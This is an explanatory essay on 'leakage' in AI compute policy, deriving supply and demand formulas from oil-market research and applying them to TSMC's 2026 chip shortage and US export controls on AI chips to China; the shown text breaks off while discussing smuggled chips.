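# Does denying compute or researchers to one AI developer slow AI or move it elsewhere?

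## What leakage is and how it applies to AI

Advanced AI development depends on three scarce inputs: specialised chips, the data centers that house and power them, and the researchers who know how to train AI models on them. Governments, campaigners and some AI developers have restricted these inputs or proposed to do so. They have barred some buyers from getting chips, tried to stop data centers from being built, and urged researchers to leave their jobs. Such measures may seriously harm their target without slowing AI as a whole, because the chips or researchers may go to another developer or country.

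In a small example of leakage from November 2026, thousands of Nvidia B300 AI processors reportedly went up for sale after a US rule targeted buyers who had been getting access to such chips indirectly (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Any chips that are sold keep working for their new owners. If the original owners had destroyed them instead, that computing power would have been lost until a manufacturer made replacements.

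Shredding the chips would be *supply removal*, which takes a quantity of an input out of use for everyone. The US rule is a *buyer exclusion*, which bars one buyer or group of buyers from an input that others may still purchase.

Most such measures start with compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms, compute and human capital as the inputs to AI development. Anyone can copy data and algorithms without depriving the owner of them, but chips are physical objects, so a seller or a government can keep them from a particular user. Researchers fall in between because a company can lose one to a rival while much of what that person knows stays with former colleagues.

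Sastry and colleagues treat shifting AI development between countries and changing the overall pace of AI progress as separate uses of compute policy. A government may aim for one and get the other. The result depends partly on who is ahead and partly on how other producers and buyers respond.

### The frontier as a maximum

The *frontier* is the capability of the strongest model that any developer has at a given time. If c₁(t), c₂(t) and so on stand for the capability of each developer's best model at time t, the frontier is

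F(t) = max{c₁(t), c₂(t), …}

The AI frontier depends only on the developer who is ahead. World oil output, by contrast, is the total from all wells, so closing any well lowers it by that well's output, minus whatever other producers add to make up the loss.

Suppose the leading developer has a four-month *lead*, meaning the next developer will reach the leader's present capability in four months. A measure then shuts the leader down overnight, and nobody inherits its chips or staff. The strongest remaining model is the second developer's, which matches what the leader had four months ago. The frontier has moved back four months, and future advances arrive four months later than they would have.

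Four months is the most that the shutdown can achieve if the second developer keeps its old pace and the gap would have stayed the same. The setback shrinks if the leader's inputs pass to the second developer. Say that the additional chips and staff let it make 1.25 months of progress, at the old rate, in every calendar month. It then recovers a quarter of a month each month, and after 16 months it stands where the leader would have stood. (These figures are illustrative.)

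The setback can exceed the lead in one case, when the second developer had been learning from the leader by reading its publications or training on its models' outputs. Shutting down the leader then slows the second developer too. The lead therefore caps the setback only when developers advance independently of each other, and they rarely do so completely.

Removing a follower does not directly change the frontier, because the leader sets it. Indirectly, the leader might get the follower's chips and move faster, or it might slow down once nobody is close behind. The follower's absence would also matter if the leader later stopped, because the frontier would then drop to the third developer's level.

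### Removing supply

Economists call the share of removed supply that other producers replace *leakage*, and they have worked it out most fully for fossil fuels. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) derives leakage for crude oil, and the same derivation applies to any good with a market price. A cut in supply raises the price, which leads other producers to make more and buyers to buy less. The more strongly producers react relative to buyers, the greater the leakage.

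Let S(p) be the quantity that producers supply at price p, and D(p) the quantity that buyers want at that price. The market clears when the two are equal:

S(p) = D(p)

Now take q units out of supply. The price has to adjust until

S(p) − q = D(p)

To find out how far the price moves for each unit removed, differentiate both sides with respect to q. S′ and D′ are the slopes of supply and demand:

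S′(p) · dp/dq − 1 = D′(p) · dp/dq

Solving for the change in price gives

dp/dq = 1 / (S′(p) − D′(p))

Producers supply more at higher prices, so S′ is positive. Buyers want less, so D′ is negative. The denominator is therefore positive, and the price rises. The extra output from other producers equals the slope of their supply multiplied by this rise in price, and that is leakage:

L = S′(p) / (S′(p) − D′(p))

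Slopes depend on the units of measurement, so economists prefer elasticities. The *supply elasticity* η is the percentage rise in the quantity produced when the price rises by one percent. The *demand elasticity* ε is the corresponding percentage change in the quantity bought, a negative number. With Q for the quantity traded, η = S′(p) · p/Q and ε = D′(p) · p/Q. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p/Q then yields

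L = η / (η − ε)

The rest of each removed unit, a share of −ε/(η − ε), is a real fall in use.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for the chip market. Makers sell 10 million AI chips a year, and someone takes 100,000 of them, or one percent, out of use. With η = 0.1 and ε = −0.6, producers can hardly raise output and buyers are moderately sensitive to price. The price rises by 1/0.7 percent, or about 1.4 percent. Other makers produce about 14,300 more chips and buyers go without about 85,700, so leakage is about 14 percent.

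If producers can expand easily, with η = 2, the same removal raises the price by less than 0.4 percent. Other makers then replace about 76,900 of the 100,000 chips, so leakage is 77 percent.

Leakage depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities. If buyers responded so little to price that ε was −0.1, leakage would be 50 percent even with η at 0.1. This matters for AI because well-funded developers in a race may pay almost any price. But leakage of 100 percent, which some participants in the US debate on oil drilling have asserted, would require either that buyers take the same quantity at any price or that producers supply any quantity at a constant price. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible for oil. If producers cannot raise output at all, leakage is zero, however little buyers respond to price.

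No one can observe leakage directly. If a well in New Mexico closes and another elsewhere in the world pumps half a barrel more, nobody can trace the half barrel to the closure. Prest and colleagues therefore calculate leakage from elasticities, and the same method would apply to chips.

The formula also requires *additionality*, meaning that somebody would otherwise have used the removed units. Retiring an oil field that was about to close for lack of profit changes nothing, and neither does buying chips that would have stood idle.

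### Excluding a buyer

Buyer exclusion works through the same market from the other side. A buyer who would have taken q units may no longer buy, so q comes off demand:

S(p) = D(p) − q

Differentiating as before gives

S′(p) · dp/dq = D′(p) · dp/dq − 1

and therefore

dp/dq = −1 / (S′(p) − D′(p))

The price falls by exactly as much as it rose when supply was removed. Producers respond by making less: total output falls by η/(η − ε) of the excluded buyer's quantity. The other buyers respond to the lower price by taking more. Their share of the excluded buyer's quantity is the *relocation share*:

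R = −ε / (η − ε)

The two shares add up to one because each chip that the excluded buyer no longer gets either goes to someone else or is never sold.

The table applies both formulas to 100,000 chips in the illustrative market above, with ε = −0.6 throughout.

| | Supply slow to respond (η = 0.1) | Supply able to expand (η = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing 100,000 chips** | | |
| Other makers replace (leakage) | 14,300 (14%) | 76,900 (77%) |
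| Total in use falls by | 85,700 (86%) | 23,100 (23%) |
| **Excluding a buyer of 100,000 chips** | | |
| Other buyers take (relocation share) | 85,700 (86%) | 23,100 (23%) |
| Total output falls by | 14,300 (14%) | 76,900 (77%) |

While chip supply is more or less fixed, removing chips reduces the total available, and excluding a buyer mostly moves chips to other owners. Once supply can expand, other makers replace most of the chips removed, but excluding a buyer mostly shrinks the industry, because manufacturers do not build the capacity that buyer would have paid for. The effect of a restriction can therefore change over time even if its terms stay the same.

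The effect on the frontier also depends on who receives the relocated chips. Suppose the excluded buyer is a follower and the leader makes a third of all remaining purchases. With slow supply and a proportional share, the leader receives about 28,600 of the follower's 100,000 chips, so the measure slightly helps the developer at the frontier. If the excluded buyer is the leader, its chips go to the companies behind it, which shortens the setback to the frontier.

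### Where the formulas stop holding

Both formulas describe small changes in a market with one world price, no rationing and identical units. The market for AI chips meets none of these conditions and is far from meeting some of them.

Elasticities may change as the price moves away from its current level, so estimating leakage from a large intervention takes more care. The error may still be small. If a measure removed 30 percent of all suppliers and the elasticities stayed constant at 0.1 and −0.6, the price would rise by about two thirds, and leakage would be 12 percent instead of 14. The greater uncertainty is whether elasticities stay constant when the price rises that much. A very high price may bring *induced entry*, meaning that new producers or developers enter because the business has become worthwhile.

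Crude oil comes close to having a single world price, but AI chips do not, because the exclusions themselves split the market. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price of a rack of B300s at $2.8 million after a surge. (GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for this type of chip.) Some excluded buyers stay in the market and pay a premium instead of disappearing as they do in the model, so an exclusion frees fewer chips for others than the excluded buyer used to purchase.

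Rationing is the most serious departure from the derivation, which assumes that the price rises until supply and demand match. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for designers such as Nvidia, has chosen not to raise prices that far. *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’* (Morales, 2026) reports that Wei told shareholders in June 2026 that meeting demand would take a long time but that he would keep prices stable. Customers therefore wait in a queue, and TSMC decides how much each one gets.

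In a market where buyers queue for a limited supply at a set price, leakage is almost complete when a buyer is excluded and almost zero when a supplier is lost. If TSMC drops one customer, the next in the queue buys the whole quantity at the same price, so the relocation share is close to 100 percent. If a factory burns down, no price rise brings more output from elsewhere, so leakage in the short run is close to zero. Investment still responds to the length of the queue, but losing a buyer does not discourage it until the queue is gone. This delays the point at which an exclusion begins to reduce total output.

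The units are also not identical. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and the same number of chips scattered over small sites is a poor substitute. Rents reflect this. In early December 2026, Elon Musk said that rents for large clusters with fast links were rising sharply while those for smaller systems without them were falling, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). Chips that leave an excluded buyer in small lots may therefore add little to anyone's frontier training, even if the measured relocation share is high. The assumption that units are identical is even weaker for researchers, whose abilities differ far more than those of chips.

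Finally, losing chips does not reduce capability proportionally, because developers who are short of chips look for ways to do more with the ones they have. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, told Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, that limited access to GPUs drove his team to make its own models more efficient. Better methods also spread. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that scientific progress continually lowers the compute needed for any given level of capability. They add that the most capable models will probably still come from a few developers with the most compute, as long as adding compute keeps improving models. So removing 86 chips, net of leakage, slows AI by less than 86 chips' worth, though nobody can say how much less.

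### Why compute supply responds slowly at first

Whether a restriction on chips removes them or only moves them elsewhere depends on η, which varies with how much time producers have to respond. Prest and colleagues note that short-run estimates for oil, which cover responses within a few months, are often indistinguishable from zero, while long-run estimates are larger, often much larger. They recommend using long-run values to calculate leakage, partly because traders can store oil and shift it between periods.

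The short run deserves more weight for AI than for oil. Delaying the burning of a barrel by two years does little good for the climate, but supporters of a restriction on AI may want frontier AI to arrive two years later. That delay is long compared with the leads between developers, which are a matter of months. Chips also lose value faster than oil in the ground, because newer ones soon outperform them.

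Supply responds slowly partly because there are few producers. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain for AI chips as "highly inelastic", with a few companies dominating chip design, fabrication and the manufacture of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Heim and colleagues write that some of these steps often have only one producer. TSMC alone held 75 percent of the world contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能 魏哲家直言「台積電一片都不剩」*. A producer like this adds nothing to η while it is running at full capacity, whatever the price.

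The other reason is that building takes time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how long each way of obtaining more compute takes, from plan to working result.

| Way of obtaining more compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting chips | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
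| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

A developer can quickly rent or buy chips, but this only redistributes the existing stock, so an excluded buyer's share can go to others within months. Increasing the total requires upgrading or building factories, and upgrades depend on equipment that comes largely from the Dutch company ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. These estimates suggest that η for the world's supply of new chips stays low for about two years after a shock and becomes substantial only after four or five.

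The estimates are rough. Epoch AI notes that Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, and acknowledges that heavy spending or automation could shorten other lead times. Chip factories have been slower. TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that by July 2026, TSMC's first Arizona plant was still raising its output, the second was due to receive equipment in the fourth quarter, and the third in September 2027.

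### The chip shortage of 2026

Through most of 2026, the supply of compute was about as close to fixed as it can be in a growing industry. In April Catanzaro said Nvidia's own research teams were short of GPUs because the company had sold the chips to customers. "We're all supply constrained," he told Goldman. In June Wei said that demand had exceeded what TSMC could supply and that the company was speeding up its expansion (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

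By September the shortage covered TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes and its advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple continued to take most of this capacity and that TSMC was adjusting how it divided the capacity among customers, with Amazon's chip subsidiary Annapurna gaining some. Total capacity was nearly fixed, so these adjustments mostly relocated it from some customers to others.

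TSMC still plans to double its advanced packaging capacity from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.) But other parts of the supply chain have to grow along with packaging. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) also lists optical components and circuit boards as bottlenecks, and a shortage of either can hold up finished chips even when there is enough silicon.

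In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that had appeared within weeks. The US rule that put thousands of B300s up for resale may have caused part of the overhang, although the timing alone does not prove it. Investors also began to doubt the strength of demand, and 何 mentions a 6.4 percent fall in the main US index of semiconductor shares.

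So far there is no sign of spare capacity at the factories. At a groundbreaking ceremony in Arizona on December 4, Wei told the heads of AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm that TSMC had no wafers left to give them. He said he had to divide capacity among his customers and could not concentrate it on one, 何 reports. He blamed the equipment makers, some of whom were in the room, saying they "did not give us enough tools" (Edser, *'They did not give us enough tools'*, 2026). ASML had already indicated in October that its planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026).

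Both reports can be true because they concern different goods. Musk's remarks about rents fit this, since small clusters without fast links have become easier to find but large ones have not. For the newest chips and the large clusters that frontier training requires, a low η remains the better assumption, probably until 2028. Removing some of that capacity would cut total compute almost one for one, while barring one developer from it would mostly pass it to the next in the queue. For small clusters with idle machines, a high η is already the safer assumption. Owners can switch on an unsold server within days, so taking a few thousand such chips off the market in December 2026 would hardly reduce the amount of computing done.

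## Limits on oil production

Some governments have limited oil production to slow climate change. By 2021, Denmark, France, Ireland and several other countries had curbed or banned new licences to explore for oil and gas (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*). Such limits reduce the amount of oil the world burns only to the extent that other producers do not replace the lost supply. For more than thirty years, economists have estimated how strongly producers and buyers respond to oil prices. A war in 2026 showed how producers respond when a large part of the supply disappears within days.

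### How much other producers replace

To estimate leakage for oil, Prest and colleagues collected elasticities from earlier research. They found more than 29 studies of demand, set aside those that measured only the response within about a month, and took one central estimate from each of the remaining 24. Many of these studies measured how drivers respond to the price of gasoline. Because crude oil makes up about half of that price, a 1 percent rise in crude raises the pump price by about half a percent, so Prest and colleagues halved those estimates. They discarded three values as implausibly small or large. The other 21 range from −0.12 to −0.53 and average −0.33.

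Research on supply is much thinner. Prest and colleagues found nine usable estimates, from 0.25 to 0.55, and had to accept some that came from simulation models. These average 0.42, so the leakage formula gives

L = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33) = 56%

If someone takes 100 barrels off the market, other producers replace about 56, so world consumption falls by about 44. The share replaced, called leakage, ranges from 32 percent using the lowest published supply elasticity and the strongest demand response to 82 percent using the highest supply elasticity and the weakest demand response.

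Prest and colleagues examined this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. Each of its 10,000 runs combined a supply elasticity and a demand elasticity chosen at random from their list of estimates. Leakage averaged 57 percent. Drawing the elasticities from smooth distributions instead barely changed the average.

Barrels also differ in how much greenhouse gas they cause. For this the simulation used a database of 586 oil and gas fields, which covers emissions from the well to the final use of the fuel. The average barrel causes emissions equivalent to about 520 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a barrel from the Canadian oil sands about 650. If e₁ stands for the emissions of the removed barrel and e₂ for those of the oil that replaces it, removing one barrel changes total emissions by

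ΔE = L · e₂ − e₁

If the removed barrel and the oil that replaces it both have average emissions, and leakage is 57 percent, the net saving is about 220 kilograms, or 43 percent of the removed barrel's gross emissions.

Prest and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine kinds of removed oil and 17 possible sources of replacement, running each combination 10,000 times. The net saving was generally 40 to 50 percent of gross emissions. Removing a barrel from the oil sands saved more, about 350 kilograms of emissions, but only 280 if the replacement also came from oil sands.

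Emissions fell in 98.68 percent of runs, which is strong evidence that uncertainty about the inputs seldom reverses the result. The runs did not test the formula itself. They all assumed that leakage stays below 100 percent, so emissions could rise only when dirtier oil replaced cleaner oil.

### The case against complete leakage

Leakage would reach 100 percent only if buyers ignored the price of oil or the price never moved. Prest and colleagues reject the first condition because some buyers will drive less, work from home more often, or choose an electric car when oil becomes more expensive. Industrial users and households that heat with oil can adjust as well. The second condition fails because the price of oil moves when demand rises or falls.

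Among the collected estimates, even the smallest demand elasticity that Prest and colleagues discarded, −0.04, implies 91 percent leakage when combined with an average supply elasticity. The general claim that leakage is complete is therefore wrong, but a critic who believes that buyers hardly respond to price can still argue that other producers would replace nearly all of a cut.

The economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 model implies the opposite extreme, that long-run leakage is zero. In it, owners of a fixed stock of oil eventually extract all of it and choose only the timing. A cut by one producer may lead the others to pump sooner, but it doesn't change their total over time. Prest and colleagues reject this model too, because they consider its empirical support weak and expect cheaper energy sources to leave some oil in the ground for good. The oil price would then affect how much is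 left.

### The oil shock of 2026

The elasticities behind the 56 percent describe long-run responses. The evidence on the first few months after a supply loss comes from the war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Pipelines carried some of this oil to other ports, but about 15 percent of world supply left the market, according to *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil Supply* (Kilian and Patel, 2026). The loss was more than twice the peak loss in the 1973 oil crisis. The US benchmark price rose from an average of $61 a barrel before the war to a peak of $115.

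For oil producers elsewhere, a war has the same effect as a policy that removes supply, because the price jumps for reasons unrelated to their own costs. Kilian and Patel used a war to measure how US shale companies respond to such a jump. These companies extract oil by fracturing rock, and economists have thought they react faster than other producers.

Shale producers hardly reacted to higher prices. In March the price rose by 42 percent from February and shale output by 0.75 percent, both measured as changes in logarithms, which gives a supply elasticity of 0.02. Comparing March through May with the previous three months also gives 0.02. An earlier study had estimated a monthly elasticity of 0.62, which would have meant an additional 2.4 million barrels a day in March alone.

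Oil production is limited partly by the time it takes to bring a well into production. Kilian and Patel found a median of 5.7 months between the arrival of a drilling rig and the first oil in satellite and industry data on 21,299 US wells. Finding a rig and preparing the site takes one to two months before that. Even wells that companies had already drilled but not yet opened took a median of 1.4 months to produce oil after the work crew arrived.

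Companies also held back from drilling because new wells promised little extra profit. A new well would have produced most of its oil after the market expected the shortage to end. At the end of March, buyers could still buy oil for delivery in 2027 at close to the pre-war price of $67.

Shale accounts for about 9 percent of world oil output, and Kilian and Patel treat the short-run response of conventional oil as zero. Together these imply a world supply elasticity of about 0.002. Even if the demand elasticity were as weak as −0.05, leakage in the first three months would be only about 4 percent.

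World production figures are consistent with a somewhat larger response. The May 2026 edition of the International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* put the fall in world supply since February at 12.8 million barrels a day and the loss from the affected Gulf countries at 14.4 million. Producers elsewhere had therefore added at most 1.6 million, or 11 percent of the loss. The August edition forecast that world supply would fall by 4.3 million barrels a day over the year despite growth of 1.4 million from the Americas. If output in other regions stayed level, that growth would offset about a quarter of the losses. Both shares probably overstate leakage, because some of the growth would have come without the war.

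Buyers absorbed much of the shortage by using less oil and drawing on stocks, which fell by 410 million barrels between the end of February and the end of July. The agency counted only about 1.1 million barrels a day of usable spare capacity among the OPEC+ countries, which coordinate much of the world's output. Supply rose by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October, and Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) attributed the easing of the market to recovering exports from the Gulf, where the supply had been lost.

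### What producers do when taxes rise

Ahlvik and colleagues studied the slower responses, using 84 reforms of oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019. Governments raised the tax in 54 of these and lowered it in 30, by about five percentage points on average. The data cover exploration, discoveries and output for more than 4,000 companies in countries that together produce 98 percent of the world's oil. For each reform, they compared a company's activity under the changed tax with its activity elsewhere in the same years. This separates the effect of the tax from anything that affects the whole company or the world price.

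A tax increase of one percentage point lowered spending on exploration by 2.6 percent on average, with a drop of 2.2 percent in the first five years and about 4 percent after that. Discoveries fell by 4.3 percent. Output from existing conventional fields did not change measurably, since a company that has paid for a well has little reason to stop pumping. Output from existing shale and other unconventional fields fell, though that estimate comes from a much smaller sample.

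Ahlvik and colleagues also tested whether companies respond to a tax by moving their activity abroad. If they did, a company would explore more in one country when taxes rose in the other countries where it operates. The estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study also found no shift among small companies that operate in one or two countries, but that estimate is too imprecise to exclude a shift as large as the direct effect of the tax.

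The test covers only what happens inside a company. It cannot detect leakage through the world price, because all companies face the same world price in a given year.

### Why leakage grows over time

Ahlvik and colleagues applied their estimates to a simulation built from 26,740 oil fields to include the world price. They then added a 20-percentage-point tax surcharge on oil production from 2020 to 2100. When all countries adopt the surcharge, oil production and the resulting emissions fall by 5 to 7 percent in the first five years and by 9 to 20 percent at the end of the century.

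In another scenario, only the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopt it. They produce 30 percent of the world's oil and account for 49 percent of spending on exploration. Leakage to other countries is 16 to 37 percent in the first five years, 41 to 70 percent by 2050, and 58 to 82 percent by 2100. Over the whole period it is 47 to 73 percent, which includes Prest and colleagues' figure of 56 percent. The low end of each range is for a demand elasticity of −0.5 and the high end is for −0.2.

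Leakage starts low because existing conventional fields do not respond to the price. Only unconventional fields can produce more at short notice, and most of that production is in OECD countries, so few producers elsewhere can react at first. But the price stays higher, by $7 to $11 a barrel initially and $14 to $16 by the end of the century. Companies outside the OECD therefore look for new fields and develop known ones that were not worth developing before. Each discovery adds output for decades, so the replacement output accumulates.

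Working backwards from these shares with the leakage formula gives estimates of how strongly producers outside the OECD would have to respond. The estimates are rough because the formula describes small changes and a 20-point surcharge is large.

| Period | Leakage | Implied supply elasticity (η) |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | 16–37% | about 0.1 |
| 2050 | 41–70% | 0.35–0.47 |
| 2100 | 58–82% | 0.7–0.9 |

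The value for the first five years is the same as in the example of a chip market with slow supply. It is well above the 0.02 that Kilian and Patel measured for shale, but they looked only at the first three months.

The simulation overstates leakage in later decades because it keeps the demand response fixed until 2100, although buyers find more substitutes for oil over time. But it also relies on tax reforms that companies may have expected governments to reverse. Producers who believed that the OECD surcharge was permanent would probably invest more than the simulation assumes, and leakage would be higher.

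Despite leakage, the OECD surcharge achieves about two thirds of the emission cut that a worldwide one would. So, at least in the model, countries with less than a third of the world's output can have a substantial effect.

### Cutting supply and demand together

Measures that reduce demand for oil leak too. Fuel economy standards in one country lower the world price, and people elsewhere burn more. Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, argues that governments can cancel both kinds of leakage by cutting supply and demand by the same number of barrels. If S(p) = D(p) at the current price and both sides lose q barrels, then

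S(p) − q = D(p) − q

still holds at that price. With no change in the price, other producers have no reason to pump more and other consumers have no reason to burn more. World consumption falls by the full q.

Prest's article in Resources, a publication of the research institute Resources for the Future, illustrates this with a cut of three million barrels a day. If the world uses 100 million barrels a day and the average elasticities of 0.42 for supply and −0.33 for demand apply, cutting only supply raises the price by 4 percent and lowers consumption by 1.32 million barrels. Cutting only demand lowers the price by 4 percent and consumption by 1.68 million barrels. With both cuts, the price doesn't change and consumption falls by three million barrels.

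This equals the sum of the two separate effects, so in this simple model neither cut makes the other more effective at reducing consumption. But making both cuts together removes the price change, and with it the gain to countries outside the policy.

That gain matters when countries can choose whether to take part. Prest points out that supply limits alone make oil production more profitable elsewhere. Asheim and Harstad (2026), in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*, examine the other side and find that demand limits alone lower the price of fossil fuels and so increase what a country gains from trade if it leaves a climate treaty. They conclude that the most robust treaty needs a proper balance of both. (Harstad had earlier proposed that climate coalitions buy foreign coal deposits and leave them unmined.)

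Matching cuts in oil supply and demand is harder in practice. Prest compares ending new oil leases on US federal land with fuel economy standards for cars. A lease typically takes more than five years to develop, so stopping new ones has little effect on output at first. Fuel economy standards take effect as drivers replace their cars, and the price will move whenever one cut gets ahead of the other. Resources for the Future's *For Policies That Target Oil Demand and Supply* describes the 2022 report as mainly an explanation of the theory, and no government has yet deliberately tried the pairing at a scale that would test it.

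For AI, pairing would mean limiting both chip production and the number of chips developers may buy. While demand for chips exceeds supply, the purchase limit would add little to the production limit. Later, it would help by reducing unmet demand, which would weaken the incentive to build new factories, otherwise the main source of leakage.

### From barrels to chips

The oil evidence supports the expectation that leakage starts low and rises as producers invest. Leakage would probably rise faster for chips, because oil companies have to find a field before they can develop it, a step chipmakers don't have. In a simulation by Ahlvik and colleagues, oil leakage is still growing after eighty years, while Epoch AI estimated that a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. Estimates of oil leakage in 2050 may therefore be a better guide to chip leakage in the 2030s than estimates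 of oil leakage after five years.

Expectations should matter for chips as they did for shale. Factories take years to build and must then earn back their cost, so manufacturers have little reason to expand during a shortage they expect to end soon. A short pause in AI development would therefore cause less leakage than a permanent limit of the same size. But if governments announce a temporary limit and keep extending it, manufacturers may stop believing the end date and invest as if the limit were permanent.

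Leakage also depends on which producers a limit covers. Early leakage in the OECD scenario stays low because OECD countries hold most of the fields that can respond quickly, even though they produce less than a third of the world's oil. The effect of a limit on chips would likewise depend less on the share of current output it covers than on whether it includes the companies that could expand.

Oil, unlike chip-making capacity, is also depleted by use. A producer who pumps more today has less to sell later, and the cheapest fields eventually run out. A chip factory built in response to a restriction can keep making chips long after the restriction ends.

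Stored oil is also as good as fresh oil, and buyers got through the first months of the 2026 war partly by using their stocks. Chips soon become outdated, so a stockpile of them can cover a shortage of months but not of many years.

Finally, barrels of oil are nearly interchangeable. Even Canadian oil sands, which Prest and colleagues count among the dirtiest sources, cause only about a quarter more emissions per barrel than the average. Chips, however, improve with each generation, so the replacements for a lost batch would often be newer. If each new chip does twice the work of an old one, other makers can restore all the lost computing power with half as many chips. Leakage would then be 50 percent measured in chips but 100 percent measured in computing power.

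The 56 percent figure for oil was calculated using 30 published elasticities, nine of them for supply, rather than observed. The AI chip market in its present form is only a few years old and has no comparable record, so the oil figures can indicate the direction of change over time for chips but not the size of the leakage.

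## US export controls on AI chips to China

Since October 2022, US exporters have needed a licence to sell China the chips used to train the strongest AI models. The controls restrict who can buy the chips, so while factories are running at full capacity, most of the chips Chinese companies cannot buy should go to other customers. The controls may therefore have slowed Chinese developers without slowing progress at the frontier, where US companies have led throughout. Judging the effect on Chinese developers requires knowing what they used instead and how good their models became. The effect on the frontier depends on who got the chips that Chinese companies could not buy.

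### The rules from 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip needed a licence only if it both computed fast and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which matched its H100 in AI computing speed but had slower links, and sold it legally in China for about a year.

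In October 2023 BIS dropped its link speed test and used only computing performance, which brought the H800 under the controls. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* also lists a new duty to notify the government about chips just below the limit, and a worldwide licence requirement that depends on where a company is headquartered instead of where the chips are delivered. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, but allowed sales again that summer.

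BIS next loosened the controls. On January 15, 2026, it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips and began reviewing applications case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines these chips mainly by total processing performance, which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 21,000, and the H200 scores about 15,800. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order or divert factory capacity from US customers. It also cannot send China more than half as many units as it ships to US users.

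*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the fastest chip under export control with the fastest one China could get, and finds that the new policy could shrink the ratio from 23.6 to 3.54. The fastest chip a Chinese developer could legally buy thus became about 6.7 times faster, provided that BIS granted the licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

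The January rule still presumed that licences to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China would be refused, and in guidance of May 31 BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for them. But Chinese companies could still rent time on chips abroad that they could not buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On November 19, 2026, BIS restricted this too, by requiring a licence when an exporter knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across linked sites. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,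 except for US-owned users.

The threshold of twelve million is equivalent to about 760 H200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same computing speed as H200s, so the threshold is little more than a third of that cluster. Data centers that already rent out more than the threshold to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

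### What Chinese developers used instead

Rented chips were probably one of the largest substitutes until November. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the new rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, that sum would pay for about 480,000 chips for one year or 160,000 for three. The figure covers only deals disrupted in the first two weeks or so, and some of them may go ahead under a licence. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more of their training in China and run finished models in foreign data centers.

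Another substitute is restricted chips that reached China anyway. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and one million chips. They arrived over several years, and the oldest are now slow by current standards. Even so, there are too many to estimate China's computing power from Nvidia's legal sales alone.

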